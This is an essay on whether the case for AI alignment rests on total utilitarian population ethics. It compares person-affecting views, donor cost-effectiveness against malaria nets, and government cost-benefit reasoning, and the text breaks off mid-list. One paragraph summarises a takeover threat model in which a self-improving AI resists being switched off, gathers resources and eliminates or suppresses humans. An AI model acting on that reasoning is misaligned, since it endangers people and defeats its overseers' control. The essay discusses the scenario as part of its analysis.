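# Does the case for AI alignment depend on total utilitarian population ethics?

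## The argument from future lives, and the views that reject it

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that their makers and the public intend. A powerful system that pursues other goals is misaligned. Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy about comparing outcomes that differ in who exists or how many people exist. Typical questions are whether the world would be better with more happy people in it, and whether a couple does anything wrong by not having a child who would have had a good life.

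A well-known argument for treating misalignment as a top priority appeals to future lives. If a misaligned AI kills everyone, the people alive at the time lose their lives, and an enormous number of happy people who could have lived later never will. The argument puts nearly all its weight on the later people. That weighting requires the total view, or totalism, according to which an outcome is better the larger its sum of welfare, so that adding a happy life is good in itself. Many philosophers reject the total view. Whether rejecting it also undermines the case for alignment work depends on which view they hold instead, what exactly the AI does, and how strong a claim the case is meant to support.

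### "Astronomical Waste"

The argument's usual source is a short paper, Bostrom's (2003) *Astronomical Waste*, which starts from the energy that suns radiate into empty space, which an advanced civilisation could use to support people. Bostrom put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, at 10¹³, and supposed that each could sustain about ten billion biological humans. That makes 10²³ people at any one time, and more than ten trillion potential lives lost for every second that settlement is delayed. The loss is far bigger if minds can run on computers. Bostrom assumed that each star could power 10⁴² operations per second and that a human brain needs 10¹⁷, so the supercluster could support 10³⁸ lives a century, or roughly 10²⁹ for each second of delay. He thought the exact figures mattered less than the fact that they are huge.

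So far this sounds like a case for haste. Bostrom drew the opposite lesson. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone can cause or prevent last years or decades, so a delay shaves a sliver off the front of a very long future. An existential catastrophe, which he defined as one that wipes out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically cuts its potential, takes nearly all of it. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, and hence his best-known figure: cutting existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. For a utilitarian, he concluded, the whole of ethics comes down in practice to "Minimize existential risk!" (The title has drifted since. According to the wiki entry *astronomical waste* on an effective altruism forum, writers who use the phrase today mostly mean the cost of never expanding at all,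 where Bostrom meant the cost of expanding late.)

The argument so far is not specific to AI. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), two philosophers at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, applied it to AI in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, using deliberately cautious inputs. They assumed a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the coming century, and guessed that $1 billion of careful spending would reduce that chance by one hundredth of its value, or 0.001 percentage points. With their main estimate of 10²⁴ future beings, each $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives. They also considered a future in which humanity never leaves Earth and lasts a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species, with 10¹⁴ people in total. In that case, $100 does as much good as saving a hundred lives, while the same money spent on malaria nets saves about 0.025 lives.

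Step by step, the argument is this:

1. The future could hold an enormous number of people.
2. Adding a happy life makes an outcome better, and the trillionth extra life adds as much as the first.
3. Misaligned AI could prevent those lives.
4. Work done now can make that less likely, if only slightly.
5. We should weigh each option by its expected value (how good each possible result is, times its probability) and choose the best.

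It follows that a very small cut in the risk beats almost anything else that money or effort could buy.

The argument also assumes that a happy life a million years from now counts for as much as one today. Bostrom thought it could survive some discounting of future lives simply because they come later. Greaves and MacAskill think that even a modest discount rate defeats it, and the arithmetic supports them. At one percent a year, a life a thousand years away counts for less than a twenty-thousandth of a life now. But few moral philosophers defend that kind of discounting, so the serious disagreement is about other parts of the argument.

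### Which step each view denies

Anyone can doubt the factual steps, whatever their ethics. A reader who thinks alignment research achieves nothing has no reason to fund it on any moral view. The rival moral views dispute the other two steps, about adding lives and about choosing the best. In the table, V is the value of an outcome, w₁ to wₙ are the welfare levels of the n people in it, and W is their sum.

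| View | Formula | What it denies |
|---|---|---|
| Total | V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ | Nothing |
| Average | V = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n | That a happy life always adds value |
| Bounded | V = C × W / (W + k), with a ceiling at C | That the trillionth extra life adds as much as the first |
| Satisficing | An act is permissible if its V is at least T | That we must choose the best option |
| Person-affecting | No single formula | That the chance to create happy people gives us a duty to do so |
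| Rights-based | None | That sums of welfare settle what we may do to people |

On the average view, a long future makes the world better only if the people in it have higher average welfare than everyone else. Suppose there are ten people at welfare 80, and we add a million people at 79. Total welfare rises greatly, but the average falls by about one point, so on this view adding a million happy people makes the world slightly worse. If they were at 81 instead, adding them would make it slightly better, but adding a billion would be hardly any better than adding a million.

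The formula for the bounded view is one of many possible ones, and it is meant for outcomes where W is positive. The constant k sets how fast value approaches its ceiling. Suppose k is the welfare of a hundred billion good lives. A history of that size then reaches half the ceiling, one of 10¹⁴ lives reaches 99.9% of it, and going from 10¹⁴ to 10²⁴ lives adds only the last 0.1%. Extinction can still be very bad on such a view if it comes early enough, but we can no longer calculate the loss by multiplying by 10²⁴. Bostrom allowed for value that tails off as numbers grow, for instance because variety is part of what is good, but only if some significant component of value keeps growing roughly in proportion to the numbers. A ceiling on all value rules out such a component.

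A satisficer can accept total utilitarianism's claim about value and reject its claim about permissibility. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* defines total utilitarianism as the conjunction of the two, that the value of a population is its sum of welfare and that bringing one about is permissible only if no other available population has greater value. The satisficer instead requires only that the population's value reach some threshold T. If T is set at a decent life for everybody on Earth, leaving the galaxies empty is permissible. The outcome of an AI killing everyone would fall below almost any threshold, so a satisficer has plenty of reason to fear misalignment, but no duty to eliminate the last fraction of a percent of risk.

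Rights-based views are harder to classify because they are mainly about how people may treat one another. On these views, a company that exposes the public to a risk of death without asking does wrong by exposing them, whether or not we count the trillions of people who might never be born.

### Who counts on a person-affecting view

Person-affecting views come in more varieties than all the other views combined. On Thornley's definition, they hold that the moral weight of a person's welfare depends on when that person exists, or on whether their existence depends on our choice. The philosopher Jan Narveson gave these views a slogan in 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." The slogan usually rests on two claims. The first is that an outcome cannot be better unless it is better for somebody. The second is that existing cannot be better for a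 person than never existing, since someone who never exists cannot be worse off. Together, these claims imply that creating a happy person is not an improvement, because it is not better for anybody.

A case of Thornley's shows the appeal of person-affecting views. Everyone alive has a wonderful life, but the present generation could make all those lives barely worth living in order to raise very slightly the chance that Earth will hold a hundred quadrillion more wonderful lives instead of being empty in a century. According to expected total utilitarianism, the sacrifice is a duty even if it raises that chance by only one in a million. Most people find that hard to accept. No person-affecting view makes the sacrifice a duty, and several forbid it.

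Philosophers disagree about which people get full weight. Some say present people, those alive at the time of the choice. Others say actual people, everyone who exists or ever will. Still others say necessary people, who exist whichever option we choose, as opposed to contingent people, who exist under only some of the options. For small choices these groups differ a good deal. A girl who will be born in ten years whatever we do today is actual and necessary but not present. For big choices the present and necessary people are nearly the same. Bostrom observed in a footnote that an act with any large effect on the future also changes which sperm meets which egg, so two policies soon lead to entirely separate sets of people. A decision about advanced AI is surely large enough to do this, so the necessary people are roughly the eight billion now alive. The category of actual people is awkward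 because who belongs to it depends on what we do. Whether our descendants count as actual people now depends on whether humanity survives.

Anyone who gives contingent people no weight at all must say that it is wrong to put existing people to some small trouble to prevent a vast number of lives of pure misery. Few can accept that, so most defenders of such views adopt the asymmetry, which says that we ought not to create bad lives but are not required to create good ones. The usual motive, as Thomas (2019) explains in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, is that a person we create with a bad life has a complaint against us, whereas if we decline to create someone who would have been happy, there is nobody to complain.

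Thornley uses a table like the following to sort the views further. Each column is a possible population, a dash means the person never exists, and g is any positive level of welfare, however high.

| Person | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholas | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Vivianne | – | g | g | g |
| Mana | – | – | −1 | – |

On person-affecting views, we may choose either A or B, even though Vivianne would have a happy life in B. In D, she exists but Nicholas is one point worse off than in A. On a hard view, we must then choose A over D, however good her life would be. On a soft view, we may choose D if g is high enough, but we never have to. If Nicholas stands for the present generation and Vivianne for everyone who might come later, D roughly represents a society that gives something up so that humanity can have a long future.

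Population C is included because the view that only complaints matter has an awkward implication. Any long future will contain some bad lives, and in C Mana has one. Mana therefore has a complaint against C, while nobody has one against A, which implies that we ought to welcome extinction. Thomas does not find this compelling, and distinguishes reasons that require an act from reasons that merely justify it. Vivianne's happiness cannot require anyone to choose C, but it may justify the choice. Thornley classes the views that reject even this as "very hard", and on those views C is forbidden too.

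The last distinction concerns swapping one person for another.

| Person | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 100 | – |
| Unhealthy | – | 1 |

Nobody exists in both columns, so on a narrow view we may create either person. On a wide view we must create Healthy, because wide views treat the two as if they were one person who could have had 100 or 1. Derek Parfit made this puzzle famous as the non-identity problem. It matters a great deal for any harm that reaches beyond the present generation, since most of the victims of a bad policy would never have existed under a good one.

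A numerical example shows how these distinctions combine. Thomas sketches a wide and hard view, which he thinks is probably the most popular type. It compares two options by adding up the change in welfare for necessary people, the change for contingent people (counting only as many as exist in the smaller group), and the negative welfare of any bad lives among the surplus. Suppose one option leaves Adam at 10 and one later person at 2, while another leaves Adam at 9 and three different later people at 8 each. Adam loses 1, one later life counts as a gain of 6, and the two surplus lives count for nothing because they are good. The second option comes out ahead by 5, whereas on the total view it would be ahead by 21. If the first option had no later person, only Adam's loss would count, and the second option would be impermissible. On this view, then, the present generation can have a duty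 to accept a loss to improve the future if later people will exist either way, but it may not accept the same loss to create later people when there would otherwise be none.

That result does not transfer directly to AI, because the example concerns only the later lives. An AI that kills everyone also kills Adam, and every view in this family counts his death in full.

Thomas also addressed a gap that had made person-affecting views hard to use. Alignment work changes probabilities, and existing theories of the asymmetry included almost nothing about probability. The standard theory of choice under risk does not fit them neatly, because it assumes that if we ought to choose x over y and y over z, we ought to choose x over z. The asymmetry strongly suggests that this assumption is false. Thomas proved that, for choices between two options, three fairly modest principles are enough to extend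 a theory from cases where outcomes are certain to cases where they are risky. The extension is simple for the wide and hard view, which uses the same calculation with expected numbers of people and expected totals of welfare.

### Three ways for it to end badly

The differences between the views matter more because misalignment could lead to several kinds of disaster. Everyone might die. People might survive, perhaps in some comfort, but lose all control over what happens to them. Or bad values might come to govern the world permanently, which philosophers call value lock-in.

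Human extinction and permanent suppression could come about in much the same way. In the takeover story that Greaves and MacAskill summarise, developers build an AI about as capable as a human, it designs better versions of itself, and it soon surpasses everyone. Whatever its aims, it is more likely to achieve them if it has more resources and is not switched off, so it has reason to take over and then either eliminate human beings or suppress them permanently. Such a takeover can also lead to lock-in, with the AI's goals becoming the values that last. Greaves and MacAskill also describe how people could cause lock-in. An authoritarian state develops superintelligence first, uses AI police and soldiers to make revolt impossible, and finally hands power to an AI successor trained on the leader's ideology. Because software can copy itself and does not age, the regime could last indefinitely.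 The AI in this story is misaligned with everyone except its makers, but the story is still relevant because the outcome could also be permanent and some of the same policies would help.

Bostrom's category of existential catastrophe includes extinction, loss of control and lock-in. Grouping them together is reasonable enough on the total view, since each can forfeit most of the welfare that the future might have held. On a person-affecting view, they differ. Extinction is bad only because eight billion people die. Loss of control is as bad as it is for the people who live through it. A large population exists whether or not lock-in occurs, and Greaves and MacAskill hope to persuade non-totalists on that basis.

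### How likely people think it is

Most surveys do not separate these outcomes. The most cited one asked AI researchers in 2023 for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the answers of the 1,321 researchers who got this wording and found a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. The wording seems not to have driven the result, since three versions of the question gave a median of 5% and a fourth gave 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a newer poll with a narrower question. In May and June 2026, a panel estimated how likely AI is to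 cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. For the period to 2100, the median expert gave 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid, meaning that by 2030 AI matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical work. For the period to 2030, the corresponding medians were 0.08% and 1%.

The evidence on loss of control and lock-in is thinner. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, in rounds that let each see the others' reasons. With business as usual, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 at about 17% from misalignment and 18% from power centralization; with pragmatic countermeasures, they put it at 9% and 11%. But the threshold for "catastrophic" was a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of the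 end of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert saw roughly a 25% chance that, with rapid AI progress, two of today's eight largest democracies turn authoritarian by 2040, which would be only a step towards lock-in. Even so, researchers have become more worried. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that in September 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, described a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

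These numbers are uncertain, and a spread from 0% to 70% among people in the same profession shows only that they disagree. Still, the numbers are far above the 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill thought cautious in 2021. If the risk were one in a billion, alignment work could be worth the money only if the future were astronomically large. But a one percent risk that everyone dies means an expected eighty million deaths among people already alive, so the argument doesn't need to count future lives.

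### Three claims

People who say that alignment matters may mean any of three things. The weak claim is that misalignment would be very bad. The middle claim is that the world should spend far more on preventing it. The strong claim is that preventing misalignment is the most important cause, ahead of even global poverty and pandemics.

The weak claim depends very little on population ethics where the outcome is mass death, since every view discussed above condemns the killing of billions. It is less secure where people live on comfortably under an AI's rule. The middle claim also depends on facts: how large the risk is, how much a given sum would reduce it, and what the money would otherwise achieve. Someone could hold the total view and reject the middle claim because they despair of the research, or hold a strict person-affecting view and accept it. Totalism seems best suited to supporting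 the strong claim. Bostrom wrote that for standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", and he bases that conclusion entirely on the size of the future.

Bostrom was also the first to see how much weaker this argument becomes if future people don't count. He estimated that, on a person-affecting version of utilitarianism, sudden extinction would cut about forty years from each of the six billion lives then in progress. That put it in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, and made existential risk "a very important but not completely dominating concern". But he added that if there is even a 1% chance that people now alive will survive long enough to enjoy a hugely extended life in an advanced civilisation, they have an enormous amount to lose from a catastrophe, and that loss alone might make existential risk the dominating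 concern again. They would also miss that extended life if they died of old age before the technology arrived, so a person-affecting utilitarian has a reason for speed that a total utilitarian can ignore. Bostrom was still working out how to balance speed against safety in 2026.

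## A donor compares alignment work with malaria nets

Bostrom guessed that, for someone who counts only living people, the risk of extinction is about as serious as poverty, hunger or disease. A donor can check this guess by comparing what the same donation would achieve at different charities. Thornley describes a donor with $4,500 to give. With that money, the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys insecticide-treated bed nets, would save one child, who would live another 70 years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works against nuclear war, would raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). If survival leads to 10¹⁷ more good lives of 70 years each, the nuclear charity adds ten lives in expectation, or 700 years, compared with 70 years from the nets.

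If future people are not counted, the nuclear charity does almost no good. The eight billion people now alive have roughly 260 billion years of life left in total, and 10⁻¹⁶ of that is less than a quarter of an hour. Thornley chose the 10⁻¹⁶ probability to make a point about future lives, so it is not evidence of what any real charity achieves. A donor who counts only people now alive needs to estimate how many years of life those people would lose and how much a given donation lowers the chance of that loss.

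### Lewis's estimate

Lewis, in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, made a rough estimate of both in 2018, for extinction from any cause. The calculation has four steps:

1. The world had 7.6 billion people, with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone died tomorrow, each would lose 32.5 years on average, or 247 billion life-years in all.
2. The risk of extinction is 1% over the century, spread evenly, which makes it one in 10,000 each year.
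3. A project costing $1 billion a year cuts that risk by a hundredth of its value, from 0.01% to 0.0099%. The difference is one in a million.
4. A millionth of 247 billion is 247,000 life-years. At $1 billion, each costs about $4,000.

Lewis admitted that the first step is naive. (It comes out a little low, since people who have already reached 38 tend to live past 70.5.)

Lewis's own answer was higher than $4,000, with a mean of $9,200 per life-year and a range from $1,500 to $26,000. The gap comes from how he averaged. He entered the uncertain inputs as ranges instead of single numbers. For example, a reader worked out in the comments on *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* that the cut in the risk ran from 0.5% to 2%. With those ranges, the project saves about 330,000 life-years a year on average, which would make the price about $3,000 per life-year. But $9,200 is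 an average of prices, and a few very bad cases can raise such an average a lot. Suppose the billion is equally likely to save 50,000 life-years or 610,000. It saves 330,000 on average, at $3,000 each, but the price is $20,000 in the bad case and $1,600 in the good one, which average almost $11,000. A donor who wants to save as many years as possible in expectation should use the $3,000, so the figure people quote from Lewis makes the cause look about three times as expensive as his model implies.

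A far more important assumption in the model is that the $1 billion must be spent again every year, with each payment lowering the risk for that year only. One reader took the $1 billion to be a single payment that lowers the risk for the whole century, and got $40 per life-year. Lewis replied that the hundredfold improvement would be correct in that case, but only on views that count later people in place of those now alive. On stricter views the gain is smaller, because the people who count keep dying of other causes. Alignment work probably includes both kinds of spending. A training method that makes AI systems safer could keep working for years after its discovery, but monitoring requires new spending every year.

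Lewis concluded that reducing extinction risk is unlikely to be the best use of money on a person-affecting view, and added that we should be suspicious if it were. He still thought it was good value compared with what rich countries pay for extra healthcare. Governments can justify the spending more easily than donors can, since American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*.

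### The price to beat

At $4,500 per life saved and 70 years per life, malaria nets cost about $65 per life-year. Recent estimates are similar. *Our Top Charities* (2025), a list from GiveWell, a leading charity evaluator, puts nets at $5,500 per life saved for the grants GiveWell directed in 2022–24, and its three other recommended programmes at $3,500 to $4,500. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes the evaluator's largest grant ever, $276 million for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which GiveWell expects to prevent 67,000 deaths at about $4,100 each. If the children saved live another 70 years, all these estimates come to between $50 and $80 per life-year.

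The nets therefore beat Lewis's project by a factor of about sixty. How good would alignment work have to be to draw level? The condition is:

required cut in the risk = (budget ÷ price of a life-year from nets) ÷ life-years at stake

Spending $1 billion on malaria nets saves about 222,000 children, or 15.6 million life-years. People alive today have 260 billion years of life left in total. To match the nets, $1 billion of alignment work must therefore cut the chance that everyone dies by 15.6 million divided by 260 billion, or about 6 in 100,000. Lewis assumed a cut of one in a million, which is too small. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious guess for AI, one in 100,000, is also too small, by a factor of six.

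### Higher risks

Lewis's figure of 1% per century covered every cause of extinction, and people who study AI now give higher figures for AI alone. The table is based on the disaster coming at once, and "everyone" means the eight billion people alive today.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Cost per life-year if $1 billion removes a hundredth of that risk | Share of the risk that $1 billion must remove to match nets |
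|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $385 | 6% |
| 1% | $38 | 0.6% |
| 5% | $8 | 0.12% |
| 10% | $4 | 0.06% |

Recent forecasts mostly belong in the lower rows. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. In the rapid case, the same experts attributed about two-thirds of this century's risk of a catastrophe on that scale to AI, which gives a donor some reason to choose AI over other dangers to humanity. However, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to work out such odds.

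The comparison depends on how much of the risk a donation removes, as well as on how high the risk is. *Existential risk as common cause*, an essay arguing that people with very different values should all worry about extinction, suggests that even those who ignore future generations probably have to act if the chance of extinction within a lifetime is about 1%. At 1%, however, alignment work beats nets only if $1 billion removes more than 0.6% of the risk, and the evidence on whether it would is very poor.

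### What the money buys

Nobody can run a trial of a research grant's effect on existential risk, because we can't compare the world with the grant to the world without it. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review commissioned by the charity-research group SoGive, tries to value the whole AI safety field instead. It assumes that the field has between 300 and 10,000 people, who each cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year and have worked for three to seven years. It also assumes that together they have cut existential risk by between 0.01 and 2 percentage points. Each hundredth of a percentage point then cost between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion. A donor who would otherwise buy nets could pay up to about $1.7 billion to cut the chance that everyone dies by that amount, so even the top of the range looks better than nets.

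The result is less decisive than it sounds, because it follows from the author's guess about how much the field had reduced the risk. The author also concedes that the field may have done harm, because the rationalist community, the source of much of the early worry about AI, played a part in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The model's mean cost is $94 billion per hundredth of a point, far above its median of $27 million, for the same reason that Lewis's mean came out too high.

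The review collects other figures, one of them above $70 billion, but several of those are what somebody would be willing to pay to reduce the risk by a hundredth of a point, rather than what the reduction would cost. One cost estimate comes from the research group Rethink Priorities. Its default settings assume that $8 billion to $20 billion would cut existential risk by 0.6 percentage points, which is $130 million to $330 million per hundredth of a point. (The review gives $1.6 million to $4 million, apparently because of a conversion error.) These settings also allow some chance that the spending makes things worse. All the figures are for existential risk, which includes disasters that most living people would survive.

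A donor has far better evidence for nets. GiveWell checked earlier campaigns in the Congo against survey data from 2023–24 and found that malaria and child deaths had fallen by about as much as it had predicted. It is still concerned that such a large grant will lead other funders to pull back, and that the foundation has never managed net delivery on its own. Yet the middle half of its estimates for the grant spans only a factor of four, while the range for the AI safety field spans a factor of about 700. No evaluator does GiveWell's job for alignment charities. Claire Zabel wrote in the discussion under *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* that one reason is that AI changes much faster than global health.

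### When it happens, and how many die

The table assumes that the disaster strikes immediately. If it comes later, some of the people who count will already have died of other causes, and the rest will have fewer years to lose. Suppose people's remaining years are spread evenly from zero to 65, which gives Lewis's average of 32.5. People alive today would then lose 72% as many years of life to a disaster in ten years as to one tomorrow, 48% as many to one in twenty years, and only 5% as many to one in fifty years. For a disaster twenty years away, the required cut rises from 6 in 100,000 to about 12 in 100,000.

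Lewis noticed that this gives anyone who counts only present people a short time horizon. He added that the horizon would be longer if they also counted "necessary people", who will exist whatever we do. Some of his readers objected that necessary people are effectively only those alive now, because such a project changes who is born later. Lewis answered that most people with person-affecting sympathies would rather find a way around this problem than accept that a bomb becomes harmless if its timer is long enough. Wide person-affecting views offer a way around it by letting one possible person stand in for another.

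The number of deaths matters as much as the date. The Forecasting Research Institute's 5% forecast includes catastrophes that kill little more than a tenth of humanity. If the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2050, a catastrophe that killed everyone would take an average of about 22 years from each person now alive. If $1 billion removes a hundredth of that risk, each life-year saved costs $11. If the catastrophe would kill only a tenth of humanity, each life-year costs about $114. With the 1% forecast for slow progress, the two figures are $57 and $570. Nets, at $65 per life-year, fall inside both ranges. A donor who counts only living people can therefore choose either nets or alignment work without making a mistake about ethics.

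Work against the worst disasters may also prevent lesser ones. One of Lewis's commenters thought this could make the spending ten times more valuable, because disasters that kill a hundred million people are much more likely than extinction. That seems optimistic for AI. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey estimated a 20% chance that, within five years, AI will acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale that could kill millions. A 20% chance of a million deaths means 200,000 expected deaths, compared with 80 million for a 1% chance that everyone dies. Preventing lesser disasters adds a great deal to the value of the work only if they would kill a large fraction of humanity, or if the chance of extinction is tiny.

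An early AI catastrophe would also make nets slightly less cost-effective, because an AI that kills everyone would kill the children whom nets had saved. A 10% chance of extinction in twenty years lowers a saved child's expected remaining life from 70 years to 65, which raises the price of a life-year from $65 to $69. A donor who expects AI to extend lives greatly would count more years for both nets and alignment work.

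### Deaths that harm nobody, and animals

Some people follow Epicurus in thinking that death does not harm the person who dies, since nobody is left to be harmed. If they also hold a person-affecting view, painless extinction is not bad, and the only reason to prevent a disaster is to spare people fear and pain beforehand. Together these views defeat the case for alignment work as a way to save lives, but they also defeat the case for malaria nets, apart from the illness nets prevent and the grief they spare parents. An Epicurean donor should give to neither and look for the cheapest way to relieve suffering.

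A milder view has more followers among philosophers. Jeff McMahan holds that how bad a death is depends partly on how strongly the person is psychologically connected to their own future. A baby has hardly any such connection, so a twenty-year-old's death is worse than a two-year-old's. One commenter argued that this would greatly weaken Lewis's case, since a person of twenty is not much connected to the same person at eighty either. The commenter suggested that the view amounts to discounting a person's future by about 2% a year. Lewis granted that it might make his estimate ten times less favourable. But the view helps alignment work in the comparison with nets, because nets mainly save children under five, whose years lie furthest ahead and so are discounted most. At 2% a year the required cut falls from 6 to about 4 in 100,000, and it falls further if a small child's death also counts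 for less.

The most radical objection concerns animals. Another commenter pointed out that tens of billions of farmed animals and at least 10¹³ wild ones are alive now, and that many people think their lives are bad on average. If so, a disaster that killed them along with us would prevent more suffering than it caused, and averting the disaster would do harm. Lewis replied that farming may reduce the number of animals, because it destroys so much wild habitat. If only humans died out, the wildlife that replaced us could suffer for another hundred million years. He did not think anyone could be confident even of the direction of the effect, and that seems right. A donor who takes the argument seriously also has to apply it to nets, because children who survive malaria grow up to eat meat and clear land. GiveWell leaves such effects out of its figures.

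### A donor who is unsure

A donor may be unsure whether only living people count. One way to handle the doubt is to multiply each view's estimate of the good done by the probability that the view is correct. In Greaves and MacAskill's modest case, where humanity never leaves Earth, AI safety does about 4,000 times as much good as nets for the same money on the total view. A donor using this method will prefer alignment work if the total view has more than a 1 in 4,000 chance of being right, even if alignment work does nothing for the living. The choice would still depend on the total view, but it would require very little confidence in it. Someone who is 99.9% sure that the view is false may reasonably object to letting it decide where the money goes. The method also assumes that a unit of value on one view equals a unit on the other, and neither view gives a reason to think so.

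Another approach scores the options under each view on the same scale, with ten points for the best option and zero for doing nothing, then weights the scores by the donor's confidence in each view. Suppose the donor is 70% confident in a person-affecting view and 30% in the total view.

| Option | Person-affecting view (70%) | Total view (30%) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 10 | 0 | 7.0 |
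| Alignment work, if it does nothing for the living | 0 | 10 | 3.0 |
| Alignment work, on Lewis's figures | 0.2 | 10 | 3.1 |
| Alignment work, if 60% as good as nets for the living | 6 | 10 | 7.2 |

In the last row, alignment work ranks first overall, although the view that the donor finds more likely favors nets, because it does fairly well on that view and is overwhelmingly important on the other. With these weights, it ranks first only if it does at least 57% as much good as nets for people now alive. On Lewis's figures, it scores a fifth of a point for helping people now alive, and the donor would have to give the total view almost half the weight before choosing it. To score six, $1 billion spent on alignment work would have to cut the chance that everyone dies by about 3.6 in 100,000.

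Lewis made the same point with a moral parliament, an imaginary assembly in which each moral view has seats in proportion to one's confidence in it. However many seats the person-affecting party holds, work on extinction risk will get more support if that party's delegates consider it a good cause rather than a worthless one. Parties can also bargain, so the budget might be split between causes.

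### Splitting Anna

Thornley thinks person-affecting views should get less weight. He borrows a thought experiment from Parfit in which surgeons could divide Anna's brain and put each half into an exact copy of her body, so that two people, Lefty and Righty, wake up with her memories and character. Without the operation, Anna has a life worth 80 and then dies. With it, her life before the operation is worth 70, and Lefty's and Righty's lives afterwards are worth 100 each.

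Anyone with a person-affecting view must decide whether Lefty and Righty are extra people, whose happiness gives us no duty to create them. Suppose they are. A hard view then forbids the operation, because Anna has 70 with it and 80 without it. Yet the operation seems good for Anna. If only the left half of her brain survived, she would wake up as Lefty and have a wonderful life, and Righty's existence can hardly make that life worse. As Parfit asked, "How could a double success be a failure?" So the view forbids something that seems good for everyone, including Anna, the only person who exists either way.

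Giving Lefty and Righty half weight has the same problem. Suppose Anna has 10 before the operation, and Lefty and Righty have 60 each. At half weight the total is 70, so on a hard view, leaving her with 80 is still preferable. To show that Anna still gains, Thornley first imagines 10 for Anna, 90 for Lefty and 10 for Righty. Lefty's life alone would bring Anna to 100, and Righty does her no harm. Giving Lefty and Righty 60 each instead then raises their total and shares it more equally.

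The remaining option is to count Lefty and Righty in full, as if they were Anna. This fits the motive for person-affecting views, but it brings back the conclusions those views were supposed to avoid. If people could split into enough copies, they would have a duty to do so even if the copies' lives were barely worth living. If human beings reproduced by dividing, like amoebae, the present generation would have to give up nearly everything good in life for an eight-in-ten-million chance of a very long future.

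Defenders can reply that in this last sacrifice the amoeba-people would be gambling on their own future, because they survive in their copies. Thornley admits he has no further argument, only the sense that a huge sacrifice for a tiny chance is just as hard to accept when the winner is oneself. The reply seems stronger than he allows. Someone who holds a person-affecting view because they think an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody can accept duties to split, since splitting is better for somebody. The argument is a bigger problem for people who hold the view mainly because it avoids unwelcome conclusions. They could also attribute those conclusions to the assumption that welfare can be added up, or that we must do what is best, but then a believer in the total view could drop the same assumptions.

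Thornley does not claim that his argument obliges the donor to choose the nuclear charity, since the donor can resist that conclusion in other ways, such as by denying that we must always do what is best. At most, the argument shifts some of the donor's confidence from the person-affecting view to the total view. If it shifts ten percentage points, the score that alignment work needs on the person-affecting view falls from 5.7 to 3.3. $1 billion would then have to cut the chance that everyone dies by 2 in 100,000 instead of 3.4 in 100,000.

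## A government decides how much to spend

A donor who counts only living people faces a close call between alignment work and malaria nets. A government has an easier decision, because it already pays far more than $65 for a year of life. Since the 1980s, American presidents have required agencies to show that the benefits of a major regulation, in dollars, outweigh its costs. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this cost-benefit analysis to nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They conclude that governments should spend much more on preventing all three, even if future generations do not matter at all.

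### The value of a statistical life

Suppose that 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to cut their own risk of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $11.8 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. It measures what people will pay for a small reduction in risk, not what a person is worth. Agencies estimate it from surveys or from people's behavior, such as how much extra workers earn in dangerous jobs or what families spend on smoke alarms. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

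The method requires no population ethics because it measures what existing people would pay for their own safety. An official who uses it doesn't have to decide whether a happy life in the year 3000 adds value to the world. But an American agency normally counts only Americans, a bias that few moral philosophers would defend.

### From a tenth of a percentage point to $517 billion

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. On these estimates, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

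They propose a package of measures, including prototype vaccines, a network that looks for new pathogens in waste water, nuclear arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. Its benefits come out as follows:

1. The package lowers the decade's risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.
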